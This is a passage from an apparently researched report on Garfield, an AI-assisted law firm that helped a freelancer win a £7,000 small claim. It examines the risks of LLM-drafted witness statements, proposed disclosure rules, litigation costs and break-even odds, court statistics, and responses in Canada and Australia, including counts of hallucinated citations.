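Garfield's platform is not allowed to suggest case law, so it should not produce a fake case like those in Ayinde. But a client who has asked ChatGPT about an unpaid invoice might paste an answer containing a fake case into the platform as part of their account. If Garfield then put that case into a court document, its solicitor would be in much the same position as the one in the Qatar National Bank claim.

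The ban would not necessarily prevent the mistake in Cork v Smith either, because the AI invented a piece of legislation, not a case. Garfield's expert system reduces this risk, because the firm can check its rules once and then apply them to every claim. But an LLM drafting a reply to an unusual defence could still misstate the law, for example on late-payment interest.

Garfield's design does not remove the problem of supervision either. The client and Young could each check less carefully because they rely on the other, just as the associate at Pinsent Masons checked less carefully because the partner had already approved the letter.

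Confidentiality depends on the terms on which Garfield's LLM suppliers handle the invoices and messages that clients upload, and these are not public.

Small claims also offer fewer chances to catch a mistake. The council's solicitor exposed the fake cases in Ayinde, and specialist judges spotted the others. Mullen noted that a court is particularly vulnerable when nobody opposes an application. If a debtor does not reply, the court usually enters a default judgment without a judge examining the claim, so probably nobody would notice if Garfield's particulars misstated the law.

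### Why witness statements are different

A judge can look up a case or a rule, but a witness statement records a person's memory, and often only the witness knows whether it is right.

For this reason, the general court rules say that a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. A solicitor who interviews a witness and writes down the answers complies with the rule. An LLM is riskier because it may add a plausible detail that the witness does not remember.

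If a witness types "They talked about her pay in the bar," an LLM might change it to "They agreed her monthly fee in the bar." The new sentence reads better, but it adds an agreement and a payment period, the kind of point disputed at Taquidir's trial. The witness might approve it because it sounds close enough, then have to defend it under cross-examination. Editing can also make a witness sound more certain, for example by changing "I think it was March" to "in March".

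In April 2026, the High Court considered witness statements prepared with ChatGPT in *Godwin v Godwin*, a dispute between two brothers over their father's burial. One brother and his former wife said they had written the first drafts themselves and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. But the judge never saw those drafts. He wrote that he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, in a passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements*. He therefore treated their evidence cautiously and gave the statements less weight, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026).

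Taquidir's barrister admired the detail in the four statements that Garfield's platform drafted. That detail is a strength if it came from the witnesses' answers, but anything the LLM added would be a serious problem. English is not Taquidir's first language, so a polished statement was unlikely to be entirely in her own words. The witnesses who gave evidence could correct mistakes in court, but it is unclear how much the judge relied on the statements.

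### Stricter rules for business cases, looser ones for small claims

The strictest rules on witness statements are in Practice Direction 57AC, which applies to trials in the Business and Property Courts, where judges hear large commercial disputes. A lawyer who drafts a statement must take its content only from a record of what the witness said, and must sign a certificate. Under the guidance, lawyers should avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answer. The White Book, the standard commentary on the court rules, says these requirements seem to rule out generative AI if it suggests any of the statement's substance.

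Other civil courts generally require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words but don't require a lawyer's certificate. The small claims track is less strict, because Rule 27.2 excludes all of Part 32, the chapter on evidence that the own-words requirement belongs to, except the judge's power to control the evidence.

On this reading, Garfield did not break any specific rule by drafting the four statements with software. The witnesses still had to believe that what they signed was true, and the judge could have given the statements less weight, as in Godwin.

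Cross-examination gives some protection against a badly drafted witness statement. The draft rules published in May 2026 would allow more small claims to be decided on paper. Those claims would lose that protection, because the judge could not ask the witness what she meant.

### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, set up a working group on AI in January 2025. Birss, who wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment in Mazur, chairs the group. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), published for consultation in February, proposed different rules for different documents.

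| Document | Proposed rule | Likely effect on Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Particulars of claim, defences and skeleton arguments | A named lawyer takes responsibility; no special rule on AI | Little change |
| Witness statements not for trial | The same | Little change |
| Witness statements for trial | The lawyer declares that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the evidence | No truthful declaration possible if an LLM drafted the statement |
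| Expert reports | The expert explains any use of AI beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | Small, because few debt claims need an expert |

According to the paper, Garfield is an existing AI law firm that produces simple court documents, including particulars of claim, and a human lawyer oversees all of them. This fits the paper's argument that a court needs to know who is responsible for a document more than how it was written.

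The declaration for trial statements would be much harder for Garfield to comply with. Although it is a form of disclosure, it effectively bans using AI to rephrase evidence, because a lawyer who has done so cannot honestly sign it. Garfield could still use software to transcribe what a witness says, but a person would have to do the rest of the drafting. For a claim worth a few hundred pounds, that could cost more than the client is willing to pay.

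However, the proposal might not cover small claims. The working group wanted to put the declaration for ordinary civil trials into Part 32, most of which does not apply to those claims. The paper does not discuss small claims, so the rule-makers would have to extend the requirement to them, or individual judges would have to order it.

The paper's proposals also leave out people who represent themselves. Taquidir could have written her statement with ChatGPT without making a declaration, but Garfield could not have drafted the same statement for her. This would push people towards unregulated tools, which the SRA hoped to avoid when it approved Garfield. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, thinks any ban should apply equally to people without lawyers.

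The consultation closed on 14 April 2026. In a later update, the working group said it supported leaving the rules on pleadings and legal arguments unchanged, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. It had not decided what to do about witness statements because the responses were divided. In *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), Weightmans expected the final report later in the year. In mid-November, the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report, and the declaration remained a proposal.

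### Should lawyers have to disclose AI?

Supporters of compulsory disclosure argue that a judge cannot tell from the text who chose the words. The Bar Council fears that AI may replace the witness's own language or add claims that the witness would not have made unprompted. It supports the proposed declaration and would extend it to statements that are not for trial. Some American courts also require disclosure for legal arguments. The Northern District of Texas requires anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page.

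Opponents say that lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, so a declaration would add paperwork but no protection. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warns of side disputes over how documents were written, which would cause delay and expense. AI is also hard to separate from ordinary software now that legal databases include it. The Civil Justice Council adds that naming the tool could suggest that the tool, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

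For legal arguments, the opponents have the better case. Forey denied using AI, and the supervisors at Pinsent Masons did not know that their junior had used it, so a declaration might have been wrong. The immigration tribunal's form is more useful because it requires the lawyer to confirm that the cited cases are real, however the lawyer found them. The Bar Council would accept a similar statement, modelled on one in New South Wales, if the courts insisted on a declaration.

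Disclosure is more useful for witness statements, because a judge cannot look up a witness's memory. Garfield would lose little by disclosing, since its name is already on the court papers. But a judge who knows that an LLM helped still needs a record of what the witness originally said to see which words it added. The Civil Justice Council warns that AI-drafted statements could mislead if lawyers are not required to keep such a record. Garfield could keep one more easily than most firms, because its clients type their answers into the platform. If it saved every answer alongside the finished statement, a judge with doubts about a sentence could compare the two.

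## What the case cost and what it shows about access to justice

Taking Taquidir's claim to judgment cost up to £2,200, including court fees and her barrister. Many reports put the cost at about £400, but that was only what she paid Garfield. The full cost was still low for a three-hour trial, and because she won, the defendant should repay about £800 of it. For a much smaller debt, the same help would cost more than the claimant could win.

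### The full bill

O'Sullivan (2026) wrote in *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case* that Taquidir spent "just £400 on legal fees". Robbie told Australian readers that the whole win had cost less than $1,000. Computer Weekly more carefully described the £400 as Garfield's fees. One Legal Cheek reader wrote that £400 left very little for the barrister, and another guessed that Garfield had paid him.

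Dominic Li charged less than £1,000. 中国新闻周刊 says that Taquidir hired him, so she presumably paid him, although the magazine does not say so. If Garfield paid him, she spent only about £1,200.

| Item | Cost | Can a winner recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield's fees | About £400 | Only a small fixed sum for issuing the claim |
| Court fee to start the claim | £455 | Yes |
| Court fee for the hearing | £346 | Yes |
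| Barrister | Under £1,000 | No |
| **Total** | **Up to about £2,200** | **About £800** |

That leaves Taquidir to cover up to £1,400 herself. If the defendant pays the £7,000 and the court fees, she keeps at least £5,600, or 80% of what he owed her.

According to the magazine 中国新闻周刊, which put the debt at £5,000, traditional lawyers would have charged £1,500 to £3,000, and getting to trial could have cost half the debt or more. Most other reports put the debt at £7,000, and court fees and a lawyer would have come to between 33% and 54% of that.

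The magazine does not say where its estimate comes from or whether it includes the hearing. If it covers only the preparation, Garfield saved Taquidir between £1,100 and £2,600. If it also covers someone to argue the case, it should be compared with the combined cost of Garfield and Li, and she saved between £100 and £1,600.

She also paid in stages, so she did not have to put in a large sum before knowing whether she would get her money back.

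### When suing pays

A creditor who sues takes two risks: she may lose, or she may win and never collect the money. Call the chance of winning *p* and the chance of collecting after a win *q*. If both go well, she receives the debt and her court fees. She has to pay her costs either way. On average, suing pays if:

*p* × *q* × (debt + court fees) > total outlay

Suppose the debtor is certain to pay if he loses, so *q* is 1. Taquidir stood to receive £7,800 and spent up to £2,200, so the claim was worth bringing if she had a better than 28% chance of winning (£2,200 ÷ £7,800).

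The table compares this with other ways of taking a claim through a hearing. It uses £1,000 for the barrister and the magazine's range for a solicitor, and leaves out the small fixed sum that a winner recovers. Court fees are about £800 on a £7,000 debt and £155 on a £1,000 debt. The other prices are the same for both debts, because a disputed claim needs much the same documents whatever its size.

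| Who does the work | Outlay on £7,000 | Break-even chance | Outlay on £1,000 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant alone | £800 | 10% | £155 | 13% |
| Garfield, claimant speaks in court | £1,200 | 15% | £555 | 48% |
| Garfield and a barrister | £2,200 | 28% | £1,555 | Over 100% |
| Solicitor and a barrister | £3,300 to £4,800 | 42% to 62% | £2,655 to £4,155 | Over 100% |

A break-even chance over 100% means that the claimant loses money even if she wins, because the fees she cannot recover are larger than the debt. Those fees are £1,400 with Garfield and a barrister, and between £2,500 and £4,000 with a solicitor and a barrister. Garfield therefore makes the biggest difference to disputed debts between about £1,400 and £4,000, where the fees with a solicitor can exceed the debt.

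For a £1,000 debt, Garfield makes sense only if the claimant is willing to speak for herself. Even then, she needs a 48% chance of winning for the claim to be worthwhile, compared with 13% if she writes everything herself. She might still prefer Garfield if she would otherwise make a serious mistake or give up.

The same arithmetic shows when extra help is worth buying. On Taquidir's claim, a £1,000 barrister pays for himself if he raises her chance of winning by about 13 percentage points. That seems plausible, since she would otherwise have had to cross-examine the defendant herself. On a £1,000 debt, he would have to raise it by 87 points. Hiring a solicitor instead of Garfield would have been worth the money only if it raised Taquidir's chances by between 14 and 33 points, depending on the price. No published measurement compares the two.

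Most creditors never face the full bill, because they can stop after any step. A £7.50 letter about a £1,000 debt is worth sending if it has even a 1% chance of working. Stopping becomes less attractive as a case goes on. Taquidir had spent about £855 on Garfield and the first court fee before she had to pay for the hearing and the barrister. She could not get that money back by giving up, so a 17% chance of winning was enough to justify spending the remaining £1,346 or so.

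The chance of collecting matters as much as the chance of winning. If only half of successful claimants get paid, every figure in the table doubles. Taquidir would have needed a 56% chance of winning with Garfield and a barrister, and at least 85% with a solicitor and a barrister. If fewer than 28% get paid, a claimant using Garfield and a barrister would lose money on average even if they were certain to win. This is why Garfield's check on a debtor company's accounts is useful.

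The formula leaves out several things:

- **The counterclaim.** Its size is not public. Suppose it was for £3,000 and the judge would have upheld it if Taquidir lost. Her break-even chance would rise from 28% to 48%, before counting any court fees she had to repay the defendant.
- **Her time.** If she spent 40 hours on the case that she could have sold for £25 each, the real cost was £1,000 higher and the break-even chance 41%.
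- **Her ability to bear a loss.** A company with hundreds of unpaid invoices can rely on averages. A freelancer with one claim may not be able to risk £2,200, even at good odds.
- **Settlement.** Many disputes end with the debtor paying part of the money, which can be better for both sides than a trial.

A claimant who wins may receive interest on top of the original debt. She may also care about more than money, since some people would pay to prove they were right.

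### Whether barristers will stay this cheap

Li's usual rate is £200 an hour, according to 中国新闻周刊. If his two days of preparation came to 15 hours, he worked 18 hours on the case including the hearing. At his usual rate, that would cost £3,600. He charged less than £1,000, or under £56 an hour.

If Li had charged his normal rate, Taquidir would have spent £4,800 in total and her break-even chance would have been 62%, the same as with the most expensive solicitor in the table. His discount therefore saved her at least £2,600, as much as Garfield could have saved her on the preparation.

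An anonymous Legal Cheek reader argued that the price could not last because Garfield was either covering the barrister's fee, which "isn't really a viable business model", or depending on barristers' goodwill.

But junior barristers get courtroom practice in return, and new ones will keep wanting it. Garfield also needs very few of them, since only one of its roughly 700 claims has gone to trial. If the firm grew tenfold and the same share of claims went to trial, it would need a barrister about eight times a year.

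Barristers could not offer a discount like this for small claims in general. County courts held 9,600 small claims trials in the last three months of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). If even a quarter of those claimants wanted a barrister, that would be 2,400 trials in three months, far more than a few commercial barristers looking for experience could take on.

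A barrister who did these cases every week would probably not need two days to prepare. At £200 an hour, £1,000 pays for three hours in court and two hours of reading. That is little time for a 150-page file, but it might be enough if the file were well organised. Good preparation by software could therefore lower the price of advocacy, although Li's case is not evidence of this because he still spent two days preparing.

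Li is hopeful about the market as a whole, and told 中国新闻周刊 that AI could open up work previously too small for lawyers to take. But he worries that lawyers already in demand will get most of the benefit, while struggling lawyers will have a harder time.

### How many people need this kind of help

Late payment is common, although the figures journalists quote most are not official. O'Sullivan reports an estimate that customers owe small and medium-sized businesses £70.4 billion in late payments, and research suggesting that 85% of freelancers have had a late or missed payment at some point. Many of those customers will pay without a court case, and the 85% includes freelancers who have been paid late only once, even if the delay was short and happened years ago.

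The Legal Services Board's *The legal needs of small businesses* lists late payment or non-payment among the most frequent legal problems in three surveys up to 2017. In 2021 the Board surveyed more than 10,000 small businesses and found that 32% had a legal issue each year. Only a quarter of businesses used professional help with their issues, while about half handled them alone or did nothing. Just 10% thought lawyers were cost-effective, and almost one in five of those who paid for legal services used personal savings, according to the Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses*.

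These answers fit the break-even figures. A business owed £1,000 is right to think that even a good solicitor is poor value.

The Legal Services Board's latest survey of individuals, from 2023, drew on 17,688 people in England and Wales and found that 32% of those with a legal need did not have it met. The main reason was that they were unable to get professional help, most commonly because they could not find anyone able or willing to help. People were also less likely to seek professional help than in 2019, according to Legal Futures' *People becoming less likely to seek professional help with legal issues*.

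The survey supports Garfield's argument that many people go without a lawyer, but Garfield deals with only one of the 34 kinds of legal issue the survey covers. Unmet need was highest in family matters, at 40%. It was also higher among people with household incomes below £32,000 and among those whose disabilities limit their daily lives a lot. Because Garfield only recovers debts, it can't help a parent in a dispute over a child, and it helps people on low incomes only if somebody owes them money.

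Some people who cannot find a lawyer now ask a chatbot. Until recently, researchers had little evidence about this. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026) announces what the organisation calls the first large-scale study of how the public uses chatbots for legal help, carried out with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Chatbot use makes Garfield's contribution harder to judge, because a freelancer who cannot afford a solicitor might now choose between Garfield and ChatGPT rather than between Garfield and giving up.

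Better habits and new laws could also reduce the need to sue. Liz Barclay, the Small Business Commissioner, responded to the 2021 survey by calling for legal processes that help businesses to "get the contract in writing". A written contract would have removed much of the dispute in Taquidir's case. The planned Small Business Protections (Late Payments) Bill would cap how long large firms can take to pay smaller ones, according to a news item alongside *Legal problems hit small businesses for 100 billion a year*. The cap should help with slow payers, but not with a customer who denies owing anything.

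### Who uses the county court

County courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025, 12% more than in 2024. Defendants fought 279,000 claims, and 54,000 cases went to trial. The courts issued 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them default judgments, according to the Ministry of Justice.

Many of the claimants in these totals are companies that file claims in bulk, so the totals don't necessarily show that it is already easy to sue over a small debt. In the last three months of 2025, almost half of all money claims were for less than £500. In the second quarter of 2026, there were 245,000 claims that small, 21% more than a year earlier. Legal Futures reports that the ministry linked the overall rise in money claims to parking on private land.

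A parking company can spread the cost of its software and staff over thousands of similar claims, while a freelancer with one unpaid invoice has to learn the whole procedure for a single case. Garfield gives small creditors something like the parking company's advantage because it writes the rules once and uses them for every client. Court statistics cannot show how many freelancers need this, because they do not include people who write off a debt.

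### Waiting for a hearing and for the money

Garfield can prepare a claim faster, but it cannot shorten the wait for a trial. The median time from starting a small claim to trial was 36.1 weeks at the end of 2025. It rose to 37.6 weeks in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026), and to 41 weeks in the second quarter. The first-quarter figure was more than five weeks shorter than a year earlier, so there is no clear trend.

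Half of claimants wait longer than the median. According to the Law Gazette, the Association of Consumer Support Organisations complained that the ministry's switch from means to medians hides the longest delays. The mean was 48.5 weeks in the second quarter of 2026, about nine weeks longer than just before the pandemic. The average was 47.4 weeks in July, according to monthly figures from the courts service, HMCTS (2026).

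Taquidir waited at most 28 weeks, even though waits are longer in London and the South East. Other Garfield clients will probably wait longer. A freelancer owed £7,000 may earn £560 in interest over a year's wait, but only if she wins, and she cannot use it to pay her rent while she waits.

Compulsory mediation settles some disputes earlier. Court mediators handled 10,001 small claims in July 2026, almost twice as many as a year before, and 26.6% settled. About three-quarters of the claimants therefore still faced a hearing unless they later settled or gave up.

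A claimant who wins may still have to make the debtor pay. In 2025, courts issued 134,000 warrants of control, which allow bailiffs to take a debtor's goods. This was 37% fewer than in 2024. Creditors also made 43,000 applications for other enforcement orders, such as deductions from wages. The ministry says these numbers depend heavily on bulk claimants' decisions, and creditors have six years to enforce a judgment.

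The figures do not show how many judgments remain unpaid. There were far fewer warrants than judgments, but that could mean that most debtors paid, that creditors gave up, or that creditors had not yet started enforcement. The chance of collecting is therefore the least certain number in any calculation of whether to sue, and it may matter most to a claimant with a strong case.

### What one win can show

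Mark Lewis, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood, told Computer Weekly that the result validated Garfield's platform and showed that this kind of AI "works as it should" when "used properly", but one trial is too little evidence for that conclusion.

The win shows that a disputed claim can succeed at trial on documents drafted mainly by software. The platform succeeded on its first attempt, although it had human help. Before May 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that it could win a contested claim.

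One trial is almost no evidence of how often Garfield's clients would win. If they won only one trial in 20, they would still have a 5% chance of winning the first. Statisticians often treat 5% as the cutoff for what is plausible, so one win from one trial rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten wins from ten trials would rule out rates below about 74%.

The firm says it had no other trials, so this result was not selected from several. But clients choose whether to use Garfield, and most also choose whether to continue when a debtor resists, so people with weak cases may have dropped out before trial.

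The other 700 or so claims are better evidence of ordinary use, but they have limits too. Garfield says debtors defended only about 1% of them, or about seven. The county court as a whole received about 12 defences for every 100 new money claims in late 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of Garfield's disputes ended before a court claim. Young has said that 70% to 80% of letters before claim usually resolve the matter. If that held for Garfield, 140 to 210 of its claims reached court, and the seven defences would be 3% to 5% of those.

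That is still a low rate, possibly because the debts owed to Garfield's clients are unusually clear or because its documents persuade debtors not to argue. Some debtors may have ignored the claim.

Several figures would make the evidence much better, and Garfield should already have most of them:

- how many letters it has sent, and how many debtors paid in full, paid in part or did not pay
- what happened to every defended claim, including those the client withdrew
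- how often a solicitor corrected a document, and how serious the mistakes were
- how many clients with a judgment received the money, and how long it took
- the total that clients spent, including court fees and barristers

Even complete results would not show how many clients would have been paid anyway, so researchers need a comparison group. With clients' consent, Garfield could randomly assign each letter before claim to carry either its own letterhead or the client's. About 700 letters would usually be enough to detect a rise in the payment rate from 60% to 70%. If the two groups did equally well, a good free template might provide much of the same benefit.

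It would be harder to test whether Garfield leads people to file claims they otherwise wouldn't, as Young says it did for Taquidir. Researchers could give free access to half of a group of freelancers with unpaid invoices and follow the whole group for a year. Some of those without access would use ChatGPT or write their own letters, which would make the comparison more realistic.

### More claims in slow courts

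If software makes suing cheaper, more people will sue, but Garfield is far too small to affect courts that receive almost two million claims a year.

Widespread use of similar tools could have a larger effect. If they led to 100,000 extra court claims a year, and these went to trial as often as other claims did in 2025, there would be about 2,800 more trials a year, a 7% increase on the current total of roughly 38,000 small claims trials. The increase could be larger, because a customer unhappy with a plumber's work is more likely to turn up and argue than a driver who has ignored a parking charge.

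The courts may already be falling behind. In the second quarter of 2026, defended claims rose 15% from a year earlier while trials fell 10%, the Law Gazette reports. Mediation may explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, more people are joining the queue for a hearing and fewer are getting one.

Supporters reasonably reply that the quality of claims matters as well as the number. A claim with the right parties, a clear legal basis and an ordered bundle should take less time to decide than one that a litigant in person has prepared badly. The platform also sends a letter before it files a claim, which resolves some debts that might otherwise have gone to court.

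Tidy papers can still be long. Taquidir's side produced about 150 pages for a £7,000 dispute, and software makes it as easy to write ten pages as two. If both sides start producing this much, judges could get better organised cases that take longer to read.

### Weak claims and defendants without help

Lower costs also make weaker claims worth bringing. A person owed £7,000 who hires a solicitor and a barrister needs at least a 42% chance of winning to expect a net gain from suing. With Garfield alone, 15% is enough, so a claim with a one-in-five chance of success is now worth bringing.

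Even a defendant who is probably right can then save money by settling. If he has a 20% chance of losing £7,800, his expected loss is £1,560. If he would also have to spend £1,500 on a lawyer whose fee he cannot recover, any settlement below £3,060 is cheaper than fighting the claim. A claimant who knows this could profit from a bad claim without going to a hearing.

Two anonymous comments under Legal Cheek's report suggest this is already happening with ordinary chatbots. One reader said a start-up with no legal budget had used ChatGPT to wear down a rival that accused it of copyright infringement, costing the rival thousands in solicitors' fees. Another claimed to have spent nothing on solicitors while a company defending the case ran up £60,000. Neither story can be checked. In the first, the start-up was defending itself, so cheap drafting can protect people as well as harass them.

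Some protection against weak claims remains. Claimants still risk losing their court fees, and a judge can make them pay extra for behaving unreasonably. Unlike a general chatbot, Garfield also has a solicitor who is responsible for each claim. But its automatic checks do not test whether the client is telling the truth or has a good chance of winning, so Garfield relies heavily on the client's honesty and the solicitor's review.

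Garfield was built for people who are owed money, who are already more likely to have a lawyer than the people they sue. In defended claims at the end of 2025, both sides had legal representation in 39% of cases, only the claimant in 41%, and only the defendant in 3%. Without Garfield and Li, Taquidir's case would have been in that 3%. These figures include larger claims and injury cases, and leave out people who never sued because they could not afford a lawyer. Even so, when only one side of a defended claim has a lawyer, the side without one is nearly always the defendant.

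A defendant who does not understand a claim may not answer it, even if he has a good defence. More claims from cheap software would probably mean more default judgments against such defendants. A properly presented claim helps only defendants who read it and know how to reply.

Garfield or a competitor could probably offer the technology to defendants too, since Taquidir used the platform to answer a counterclaim, which is much like writing a defence. Finding defendants willing to pay for it would be harder. A claimant can set Garfield's fees against the money she hopes to receive, but a defendant who wins a £500 case only avoids a loss, and may decide it is easier to pay the claim.

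## Reactions in Canada and Australia

Legal magazines in Canada and Australia reported Taquidir's win within two days of Garfield's announcement and asked whether a similar firm could open there. Regulators and judges in both countries appear to have said nothing publicly about the case. The Queensland Law Society's magazine published the fullest professional response, saying there is no theoretical limit on how much drafting a law firm may automate, as long as a lawyer properly supervises the work.

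In Ontario, Canada's most populous province, the main obstacle for a firm like Garfield would be the rules on who may own and run a law firm. The firm would be easier to set up in New South Wales, but the court's rules would not let it use an LLM to write witness statements.

### The press coverage

The number of articles makes the reaction look wider than it was, because several repeat or adapt the same text. Canadian Lawyer published Stephen Owens's article on 22 June 2026, the day of the announcement. Australasian Lawyer ran a very similar article the next day, and NZ Lawyer's *An AI law firm just won its first court case* adapted it for New Zealand. Each version added a few paragraphs on local rules. The newsletter Insolvency Insider Canada shared Canadian Lawyer's article with a one-sentence summary. In Australia, Robbie's report for Lawyers Weekly consists largely of statements by Young,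 Long and Li, and HR Leader's *AI lawyer helps HR consultant win court case in legal first* (2026) repeats it almost word for word.

Owens argues that lawyers prefer to describe AI as a tool they use, and that Garfield shows it can also be a service that competes with them. Canadian firms already use AI to speed up junior work. A lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault described a document review that took one hour instead of six. But partners told the magazine that a senior lawyer still has to approve the output, and firms have no more senior lawyers than before. Garfield differs from this model less than Owens suggests. He points out that AI did the preparation itself, but Young also checks what the platform drafts and would face the same shortage of senior lawyers if the firm grew quickly.

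The articles also make mistakes about the date of the hearing, which was on 14 May. Canadian Lawyer says that Garfield won "last month" and then refers to "the June 22 trial". NZ Lawyer also gives 22 June as the trial date, and HRD's *An AI lawfirm took an unpaid HR invoice to court and won* says the court awarded the money that day.

The Canadian and Australasian articles call Garfield the "still only" AI-only firm licensed in England and Wales, and NZ Lawyer calls it the only one in the world. However, the SRA had authorised LawFairy four months earlier. The claim might still hold if it covers only firms that rely on LLMs, because LawFairy uses written rules to reach its conclusions, but none of the articles makes this distinction.

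NZ Lawyer makes the strongest claim, calling the result "a regulated precedent, confirmed by a court" for AI replacing a lawyer's preparatory work. But the judge confirmed only that the defendant owed Taquidir money, and a county court judgment does not bind other courts.

HRD warned employers that those who withhold payment on contractors' invoices should expect more contractors to sue. It says employment lawyers in Ontario charge C$300 to C$800 an hour. Li probably spent about 18 hours on Taquidir's case, which would cost between C$5,400 and C$14,400 at those rates. Her £7,000 was worth about C$13,100, so HRD has good reason to think that many Canadian freelancers write off debts of this size.

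### Responses from lawyers, judges and academics

QLS Proctor's *AI law firm’s win at trial signals shift for Queensland* is more careful than the other reports. It notes that outsiders do not know how much human lawyers did behind the scenes, and that other technology-based firms have followed Garfield in England.

According to the magazine, such a firm could operate in Queensland "to an extent". It would need to be a properly set up law practice. If it were a company, it would also need a director who is a qualified lawyer and makes sure someone supervises the work.

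According to the magazine, this supervision would limit the automation in practice. Lawyers must be competent, exercise independent judgement and not mislead the court, so a person who knows the facts and the law would have to review the evidence and the drafts before the client received them. The magazine suggests one possible exception, a self-service arrangement in which the client agrees that the lawyer will do only a limited part of the work. It concludes that "Queensland is not ready for robo-lawyers" but warns its readers that their work will shrink if they do not adapt.

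Garfield might already meet the Queensland standard, since Young reviews the documents before they go out. But some of these reviews last a few seconds and might not count.

Judges in both countries have discussed AI in general. Four Ontario judges discussed its risks and benefits in a webinar on 18 June, four days before Garfield's announcement, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*. In August, Australian Federal Court judge Emilios Kyrou told Canada's National Judicial Institute that Australian judges differ widely in how well they understand AI and that nobody had developed comprehensive training for them (Neilson, 2026, *‘Lack of uniformity’*). Kyrou does not use AI himself because he does not understand it well enough.

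Australian academics paid more attention to Gregory Baker, the computing lecturer who used AI agents to win his employment case. The article in Monash Lens says most Australians belong to a "missing middle" of people who earn too much for legal aid and too little to pay a lawyer. It predicts that AI will help some of them, but it also reports that the tribunal's workload has risen by 70% in three years and that the quality of cases is falling.

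### Licensing and sandboxes in Canada

Canada has no national equivalent of the SRA. Law societies license lawyers province by province, and none has approved a firm like Garfield, according to HRD. The Law Society of Ontario also licenses paralegals, who can represent clients in small claims court.

Ontario requires a licence for more kinds of legal work than England does. Under its Law Society Act, giving someone legal advice or drafting a court document for them counts as providing legal services. An English company can do much of this without authorisation, as long as it does not take charge of the court proceedings.

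A Canadian lawyer like Philip Young could set up an ordinary law firm and use the same software. But Ontario generally allows only licensed lawyers and paralegals to own a law firm, so neither a physicist like Daniel Long nor outside investors could own a share. The founders could instead sell the platform to existing law firms, which would put their own names on the documents and take responsibility for them, as some English firms already do with Garfield.

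They could also apply to a **regulatory sandbox**, a supervised trial in which a regulator lets a new kind of service operate under special conditions. British Columbia opened one in December 2020, and Ontario followed in October 2021 with a five-year pilot called Access to Innovation. Applicants do not have to be lawyers or paralegals, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply*. Once approved, they can serve the public for a renewable term without breaking the licensing laws. The first term is generally two years, and participants must accept monitoring and report to the regulator, according to CBA National's *Law Society of Ontario approves regulatory sandbox*.

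The pilot is open to services "involving any legal function" (Law Society of Ontario, *Law Society's Access to Innovation project is accepting applications*), so debt claims are not excluded in principle. A participant that does well can receive a permit to continue after its trial (Law Society of Ontario, *Technology Task Force*).

This is probably the closest Canadian route to what Garfield did, but Ontario would only permit a technology company to offer one particular service, while the SRA made Garfield a full law firm. The pilot's five years ran out in October 2026, so a new applicant would first need to find out whether the law society has extended it.

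Ontario created the sandbox because many people do not get legal help. *The Law Society of Ontario Coming to Play in the Regulatory Sandbox* (Benattar and Robertson, 2022) cites research showing that Canadians do not seek advice for more than 80% of their legal issues. Some of those issues will be too small to need a lawyer, so the figure overstates the demand for even a cheap paid service.

### Invented cases since Zhang v. Chen

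Canadian courts have also dealt with AI hallucinations. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a family dispute in British Columbia, a lawyer named Chong Ke filed a court application citing two cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side asked for special costs, which punish bad conduct. The judge refused, accepting that Ke had been naive about the risks and had tried to correct the error, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026). Ke had also received a lot of bad publicity. The judge still made her pay personally for the extra work she had caused.

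Canadian Lawyer's figure of more than 150 later rulings comes from a tracker kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (Mach, 2026) reported in May that the tracker listed at least 150 Canadian decisions since *Zhang*, some involving lawyers and others involving people representing themselves.

Other counts are similar. An analysis in Law360 Canada found 177 decisions from 49 courts and tribunals between February 2024 and June 2026. Of these, 151 involved nonexistent cases, and the other 26 involved problems such as invented statements of law and false quotations from real cases. CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* found at least 249 fake citations in 138 decisions up to mid-April 2026.

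These numbers include only the fakes that somebody noticed and a judge mentioned in a public decision. They do not show what share of AI-assisted documents contain errors, because nobody knows how many such documents people have filed.

Courts have ordered some lawyers to pay costs or fines, and some people without lawyers have lost their claims. The Law360 analysis found "marked inconsistency" in the outcomes. The problem also arises in low-value disputes. Two of the 2026 decisions cited in Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, come from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that handles small claims and disputes between flat owners and their buildings' management.

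Garfield is not allowed to suggest case law. This rule addresses the most common of these errors, fictitious cases, which appeared in 85% of the decisions in the Law360 count.

Some Canadian courts also require parties to disclose their use of AI. The Federal Court expects a declaration in the first paragraph of any document containing AI-generated content, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026). Ontario's Superior Court allows AI but holds lawyers and litigants responsible for accuracy "without exception", in the words of Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026).

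### Taquidir's claim in Ontario

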